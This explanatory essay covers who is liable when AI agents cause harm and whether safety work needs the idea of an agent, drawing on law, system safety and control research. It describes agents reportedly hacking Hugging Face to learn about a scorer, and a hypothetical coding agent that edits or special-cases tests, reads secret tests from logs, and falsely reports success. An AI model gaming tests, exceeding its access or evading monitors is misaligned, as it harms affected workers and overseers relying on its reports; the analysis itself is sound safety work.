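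## Who answers for harm when software is called an agent?

If a coding agent deletes a shop's customer records, saying "the agent acted autonomously" doesn't identify anyone who could apologise or pay, even though it sounds like an explanation. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that such statements confuse the engineering and philosophical senses of "autonomous", so people stop asking who gave the agent permission to delete records.

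Medsker and Virmani make the political claim that attributing agency to software hides the people responsible for harm. They argue for this without measuring whom people blame. Their claim is easy to confuse with an older worry that sometimes nobody is responsible.

### When nobody could have known

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this older worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they had some control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. An engineer who writes every rule a machine follows can often do that. But a machine that learns may act on rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't inspect. Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be blamed, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person meets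 the usual conditions for blame.

A company can be to blame for harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. A restaurant owner who never checks the fridge can't predict which customer will fall ill, or when, but is still to blame when one does. OpenAI didn't foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, but it already had signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. There may be no one to blame when a company tests a system thoroughly and it fails in a way that no reasonable test would have found. Even then, a court can make the company pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame.

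### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Many accounts blamed the pilots, though years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

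A clearer case came in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In these cases, blame moved from a company to one of its workers, and nobody had to believe that the car had a mind. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the political claim. If calling a car autonomous made people blame the car, the driver should have benefited.

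### Why not blame the machine?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued since 2010 that people are fully responsible for robots, because people design, own and operate them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. In 2017 she and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, opposed making some machines legal persons, an idea the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider. They argued that courts would have no good way to hold such a machine to account, and that people could use its legal status to avoid their own liabilities.

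Suppose a delivery firm could register each of its robots as a legal person with €1,000 in the bank. If one of them injured a cyclist and the damages came to €200,000, the cyclist could collect €1,000 from the robot and nothing from the firm. Bryson's argument works just as well if the robot has goals, because it would still have only €1,000.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

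*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, has become the standard example of a company blaming its AI. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he considered remarkable. He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

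The famous phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. According to the decision, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That argument would also have excused a mistake by a human employee, so it had little to do with whether software can act. The airline would probably have lost even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was an agent, since companies are usually liable for what their staff tell customers.

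### California bans an excuse

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, cites Moffatt's case as an attempt to blame the AI. It also repeats a news story that presented Rivers's phrase as the airline's own words. The committee knew of no case in which blaming the AI had succeeded as a defence, but the legislature passed the bill anyway. Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

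TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might also exclude evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and who else was at fault. The final text explicitly allows all three kinds. This seems fair, but the problem Matthias described could still arise. A company barred from arguing that its agent acted alone can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and it might rely on the same facts.

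Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites section 1714.46 to head off the argument that the agents did the hacking, not the company. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued the company in November, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the hack.

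The non-profit group's complaint alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused someone or something to access them, without permission. Section 1714.46 removes an excuse but doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. If the hackers had been employees, a court could often have treated their knowledge as the company's. It is an open question whether a court can do the same with software. If it can, saying that the agents knew what they were doing would help OpenAI's opponents.

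Criminal law has a similar difficulty. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. He urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful.

Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm it caused even if it hadn't been careless. Suppose properly isolating a test environment would cost a company $2 million and remove a 1 per cent chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, less than the cost of preventing it, so under one common test of negligence the company isn't careless if it doesn't isolate the environment. If the accident then happens, the victims bear the $100 million loss under a negligence rule, whereas strict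 liability would shift it to the company.

### Europe and unexpected behaviour

The European Union has extended its strict liability for defective products to software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

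The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias directly, stating that companies that make products capable of "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If the workings of an AI system make a defect extremely hard to prove, the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect exists unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

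The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. Lawyers will probably argue about how the defence applies to language models. A particular flaw may have been impossible to find in advance, but researchers have known for years that such models have flaws of that general kind.

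The directive also leaves out much of the harm agents do. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, and only human beings can claim. So it wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or Hugging Face, which is a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves the financial losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. A bank could do this whatever it called the software.

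The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want to bring such rules back, while a leading centre-right member says the EU's AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the Greens, compares AI to an exploding phone charger and wants a law that covers testing and development as well as products on sale. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm done before release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a law limited to products on sale might not have covered it.

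### Employees, chargers and tigers

In law, calling software an "agent" can place responsibility on the company, though people who worry about the word tend to assume it does the opposite. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The group suing OpenAI uses this idea when it says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

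Two American senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was *able* to hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw a particular attack, which would remove much of the gap that Matthias described.

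But the comparison with employees could help companies avoid liability. Employers usually don't have to pay when an employee does something wholly unconnected with the job, which English judges have called going on "a frolic of his own". A company could make the same argument about an agent that broke its instructions and attacked a stranger's computers. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger gives the company no such excuse, because a charger doesn't act on its own.

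Dangerous animals may be a better comparison. Under English and American common law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. The law can hold the keeper responsible without denying that the tiger has goals. The table compares the main possibilities in simplified form, since the rules vary between countries.

| If the law treats the software like | Who pays | How the company might avoid paying |
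|---|---|---|
| An ordinary tool | Whoever was careless | Nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| An employee | The employer, even if careful | The agent was acting outside its job |
| A defective product | The manufacturer, even if careful | Nobody could have discovered the defect, or the law doesn't cover that kind of loss |
| A dangerous animal | The keeper, even if careful | The victim caused the harm |
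| A legal person | The software itself | The company isn't the defendant |

Only the last row matches the fear that calling software an agent lets companies avoid responsibility for harm, and none of the laws and bills described here takes that approach.

### Salvaggio on stances and policy

Salvaggio thinks the AI industry's way of talking could still shape policy. Using Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance, he argues that people in the industry increasingly treat the intentional stance as the only one worth taking, and say that models are "grown, not built", as if no designer's decisions could explain what they do. He calls these people radical intentionalists. In his view, their position helps AI companies by holding the machine accountable instead of its design, and steers governments towards regulating the product rather than the company, while the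 companies call for government action they earlier lobbied against.

He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, and he rejects a strict design stance that treats language models as completely predictable or dismisses their output as meaningless. A model whose text runs code affects the world, whether or not it intended anything. He concedes that designers don't control every output, but says they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model may act.

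Salvaggio's evidence is mostly about how people talk. He cites, for example, a former Anthropic researcher who described OpenAI's agents as trying to understand how they would be graded. But California has banned the excuse he fears, and European law focuses on the product in order to make the manufacturer pay. His warning applies better to investigations. An investigator who asked only what the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do could explain the attack well without asking why OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and a shared store of packages.

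### Does the wording change whom people blame?

There is little direct evidence on whether calling software an agent changes who people hold responsible for harm. The closest experiment is about credit for a work of art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan asked people about a portrait that an AI system had helped to make and that sold at Christie's for more than $430,000. They found that describing the system as an agent instead of a tool made people see it as more human-like and changed how they divided responsibility among those involved.

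The psychologist Minjoo Joo reported in 2024 that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. But someone might blame an AI agent more without blaming the company any less, just as we can blame both a reckless driver and the friend who lent him the car.

Researchers could test the political claim by writing four versions of a news story about the same accident. Two would say that an "agent" "decided" to delete the files, and two would say that a "program" deleted them. In each pair, one story would name the company and describe its safety decisions, and the other would leave the company out. Readers would then say how much compensation the company should pay. If the amount depended mainly on whether the story described the company's decisions, critics of agency talk should worry more about stories that omit those decisions than about the words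 "agent" and "decided".

### Advice for reporters

In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli advises journalists not to borrow AI companies' anthropomorphic language, because such language removes accountability for flaws that people designed into the systems. She quotes guidance from the Associated Press (AP) that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The AP tells reporters to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect.

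Navaroli compares OpenAI's agents to a young relative who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password required only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, so the comparison is a good argument against melodrama. But the child did want to play a game, and Navaroli mentions "a ton of motivation". The story would make less sense without that motivation, and the hotel would still be to blame for its weak password.

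Reporters can follow the second half of the Associated Press's advice even if they disagree with the first. "Rogue AI agents hack Hugging Face" and "Hugging Face hacked in AI test" both leave out OpenAI, although the second doesn't mention agents. With more room, a reporter could write that OpenAI gave its agents tasks that were sometimes impossible, in a test environment it had failed to seal, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass.

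## Can AI safety do without the idea of an agent?

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to "make the failing tests pass" in its payroll program. One test checks that somebody who works 45 hours in a week gets five hours of overtime, but the program gives them none. The agent edits the test to require zero hours of overtime instead of fixing the program. All the tests now pass, a busy engineer approves the change, and the company underpays its warehouse staff.

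Many alignment researchers would first ask what training had taught an AI agent to aim for. Others would start elsewhere, either because they think an agent's aims explain too little or because they would rather nobody built agents at all. *From Agents to Relations* makes the most sweeping claim, that picturing AI as an autonomous agent with an objective itself produces failures such as reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing the intended job. It recommends learning from practices such as covenants and confession, which have sustained trust between unequal parties for centuries.

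But thinking of the software differently wouldn't have got the warehouse staff paid. The company judged the software's work by whether it passed tests that the software was allowed to change, which was a risk whatever anyone called the software.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has spent decades studying safety in systems that depend on software, such as aircraft. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can cope because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes (Dobbe, 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*). But a very accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

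Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Engineers then list the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must always satisfy. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what, and how each controller learns the results. Finally they ask how each control could fail. A controller might take the wrong action, take no action, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to how companies develop AI as well as how they run it.

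In the payroll case, the loss is the missing pay, and the hazard is that engineers rely on tests that no longer match the pay agreement. A suitable constraint would forbid any person or software from changing both a program and the standard for judging it without someone else's approval. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes turning constraints like this into formal rules that software enforces on an agent's use of tools. Here, the rule could block every command that writes to the test folder until the payroll department agrees.

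Leveson would probably criticise the instruction too. She traces nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flaws in the requirements rather than mistakes in the code. "Make the failing tests pass" leaves out the requirement that matters, paying people correctly.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They worry that an agent reads the existing code before each new task, including code and tests that agents wrote earlier. The next agent to work on the payroll program would find a test that expects no overtime and could reasonably conclude that the company doesn't pay any. They also worry that reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code. Even with plenty of time,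 a reviewer may check only that the code matches the explanation, and not whether the explanation is right.

They also describe how safeguards can weaken together, because the same trust in the agent and the same pressure to work fast affect all of them. Suppose the tests, the reviewer and an automatic monitor each miss 10 per cent of bad changes, independently. Then one bad change in a thousand gets past all three. If each safeguard's miss rate triples to 30 per cent, 27 in a thousand get through, which is 27 times as many.

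Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies track how many changes agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle, the quality of a sample of reviews, how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated, and how long people take to act on an alert. The payroll company could also count how many edited tests still match the pay agreement.

System safety researchers predict that organisations will drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face fit this prediction. But after almost any accident, investigators can find a warning that somebody missed, so a fair test needs numbers that the company collected beforehand. Judging by its recent publication list, Leveson's group at MIT works mostly on hospitals, aircraft and trains, but other researchers have applied her methods to language models.

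Leveson's approach still uses goals. In her diagrams, a controller can be a person or a machine, and it needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process it controls. She thinks accidents often happen because that model is wrong. One could describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face this way, since they were trying to pass and had a mistaken model of the scorer. Leveson would add OpenAI, its staff and its test environment to the diagram.

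### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they object to treating it like "a separate species". They predict its effects will arrive slowly, perhaps over decades, because organisations take a long time to change. They recommend keeping AI under human control as a tool and making society more resilient to failures.

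On this approach, the edited test is mainly a problem of access and recovery. The company should limit which files the agent can change, log what it does, and keep old versions so staff can undo bad edits. If these safeguards fail, the company should recalculate everyone's wages and pay what it owes. It could measure how many wrong payslips go out before someone notices, and how long it takes to correct them.

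Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views because of the events of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they call the Hugging Face attack primarily a security problem and say that known methods of control would have prevented it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

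They also think the incidents support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will come to light while agents are still bad at hiding it and unable to do serious harm. That was true of the attack on Hugging Face. However, we only know about the incidents that somebody discovered, so we can't tell from them how often agents successfully hide their behaviour.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as only one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. STABL plans to measure progress towards such a break.

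Their most disputed claim is that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. Control here means preventing an agent from doing harm even if its aims are bad. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement is partly about whether agents will get better at evading controls faster than engineers can improve them. If they do, people will eventually be safe only if the agents' aims are good.

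Control research also uses the idea of an agent. To find out whether a sealed test environment will hold, engineers ask what an agent trying to escape would do. They can take Dennett's intentional stance here without deciding whether the AI system really has goals.

### AI as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat condenses what thousands of farmers and bakers know into one number. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something a user can question. On this view, it makes no more sense to attribute wants to the model than to a library.

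They expect large models to have effects like those of earlier technologies of this sort, such as shifting power between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. They want computer scientists and social scientists to study these effects together. Print led societies to develop editors and libel laws, and large models may need new institutions too.

Someone who took this view of the payroll case would ask which human practice the agent had reproduced. Programmers often edit tests, and often for good reasons. If the company had abolished overtime, the old test would have been wrong. Public code contains both honest updates and lazy ones, and a model trained on it learns to produce both. Programmers can tell them apart by evidence outside the code, such as an email from the payroll department saying that the rules have changed. The company could therefore require a reference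 to such a message with every edited test. It could also compare how often agents and human programmers edit tests without one, and check whether companies that use the same model are all acquiring the same faults.

This plausibly explains where a model first picks up the habit, but training by reward can add tricks that no programmer wrote down. Coding agents also often look for another method when somebody blocks the first, which a library doesn't do.

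Markets are a better comparison, because a market is a social technology that can get around countermeasures without being a single agent. When a government bans a drug, the trade moves to new routes and new sellers, although nobody is in charge of it. So calling AI a social technology gives us no reason to expect that it won't get around countermeasures too.

### Building something other than an agent

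Some of the people most worried about AI agents would like to do without them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI needn't be a single agent with long-term goals, and that companies could get the same benefits from many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. Developing new services could itself be one of these tasks.

Under Drexler's model, one service would write the payroll tests from the pay agreement, a second would repair the program, and a third would run the tests. The repair service wouldn't have permission to edit the tests. The company would check that each service kept to its task, and measure how much time and money the separation required.

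Drexler was partly right, since companies sell AI as a service and most of its work is limited tasks. But developers also trained general-purpose models and ran them in loops with tools, partly because customers will pay to avoid managing each step. Separate services can also become connected in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did through their shared store of packages.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed another alternative with colleagues in 2025, and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. They think that AI agents more capable than people could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own, and would try to explain the world and answer questions about it with probabilities. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote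 for some reason, not as something to imitate.

The payroll company could ask such a system how likely staff are to be paid correctly if the engineers accept a change. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for ordinary agents, blocking any action whose probability of causing harm is too high. To check the system's probabilities, the company could collect all the changes that the system gave a 10 per cent chance of harm and see whether about one in ten caused harm.

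A guardrail that is accurate on ordinary changes may still fail if an agent keeps trying. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful edit in a hundred. If an agent submits 100 different harmful edits, and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company can prevent this by stopping the agent after a few rejections, but its engineers would write that rule only if they expected the agent to keep trying.

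People might also soon turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent. Someone could ask it which command would most likely make a program's tests pass, run that command, tell it the result, and ask again. That loop would be an agent in the engineering sense, even though the model inside it only answers questions. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on what people build around the system as well as on how they train it.

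### When the agent finds another way

Suppose the payroll company locks its test files. The agent then gives the program a special rule, which pays overtime to anybody who works exactly 45 hours, the case in the test, while people who work 46 still get no overtime. The company adds secret tests, and the agent finds a copy in a log file. Someone who says that the agent is trying to get the tests to pass has a good chance of predicting the second and third tricks after seeing the first, while someone who treats the tricks as three separate faults will write a new rule for each one after the damage is done.

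The best reason for keeping goals in safety work is that a goal can describe what several failures have in common, and so help engineers anticipate one that hasn't happened yet. It can also connect failures in different places. If the failures come from a tendency the model learned in training, they will probably appear at every company that uses the model, though each company may see only one odd edit in its own logs.

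*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 real safety failures. The serious ones often involved unauthorised changes, misleading claims to have finished, or failures to stop safely. An agent that edits a test and then reports that all the tests pass has done the first two. A collection like this shows which failures recur, but to learn whether an agent would have found another way if stopped, researchers have to block it and watch what it does.

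Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in one of their methods, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Leveson's idea of a hazard is less vulnerable, because it describes a bad state without saying how the system might get there. If the constraint is that payslips must match the pay agreement, a clerk could check 50 random payslips by hand each month, and it wouldn't matter which trick the agent had used. If one payslip in five were wrong, the check would miss the problem only about once in 70,000 months (0.8⁵⁰). But if only one in a thousand were wrong, it would miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. It would do even worse if the agent could find out in advance which payslips the clerk would check.

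People who study only the agent's goals can miss just as much. They may discover why it favours passing tests, but not why the company let it edit the payroll tests or why the engineer approved the edit. An engineer with six hours a day for reviews can spend half an hour on each of 12 changes, but only three minutes on each of 120. Retraining the model might make bad edits rarer, but it wouldn't give the engineer more time for each review. Cugurullo might add that nobody had consulted the warehouse staff, who would have been the first to notice the missing money.

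An organisation can do enormous harm with software that nobody would call an agent. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The system had no safeguard that took account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and asking what goals the software had would not have helped any of them.

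For most failures, investigators can find out which kind of explanation they need. The table lists some things the payroll company might discover and where it should probably look first in each case.

| What the company finds | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Agents edit tests only in projects where they have permission and nobody checks | Permissions and review |
| More bad edits get through after managers shorten reviews | Staffing and deadlines |
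| Bad edits suddenly become common after a model update | The choice of model, then the monitoring, which engineers had adjusted to the old one |
| Agents edit tests in the same situations as the company's programmers do | The company's own habits and its instructions |
| Agents find new ways to pass after the company locks the tests | The model's training, which usually means asking its developer |
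| Unrelated companies using the same model report the same tricks | The model's training again |

Many of the researchers already expect this division of work. Carlucci and colleagues say their methods complement tests of the model itself. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues use Leveson's method to study how people might lose control of AI, and say they don't attempt to address alignment. Some people in AI safety have also taken up her ideas. A forum post named after her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, treats loss of control as a process that unfolds over time and advises readers to "think up the chain", from a particular deployment to the systems around it.

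The proposals still compete over what to fund and what to build, since a company can't both improve its controls on an agent and decide not to have one. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on controlling agents. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and, where lives are at stake, would often use a simpler model or no AI. Bengio would avoid building very capable agents until somebody knows how to make them safe.

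The right choice depends a good deal on whether people can recover from the first failure. The payroll company can pay the missing overtime next month, so locked files and a clerk with a calculator may be all it needs. If an agent runs part of a power grid, its operators might not be able to undo the damage from a first failure. They would have much more reason to find out what it is trying to do before connecting it, or to leave it disconnected.
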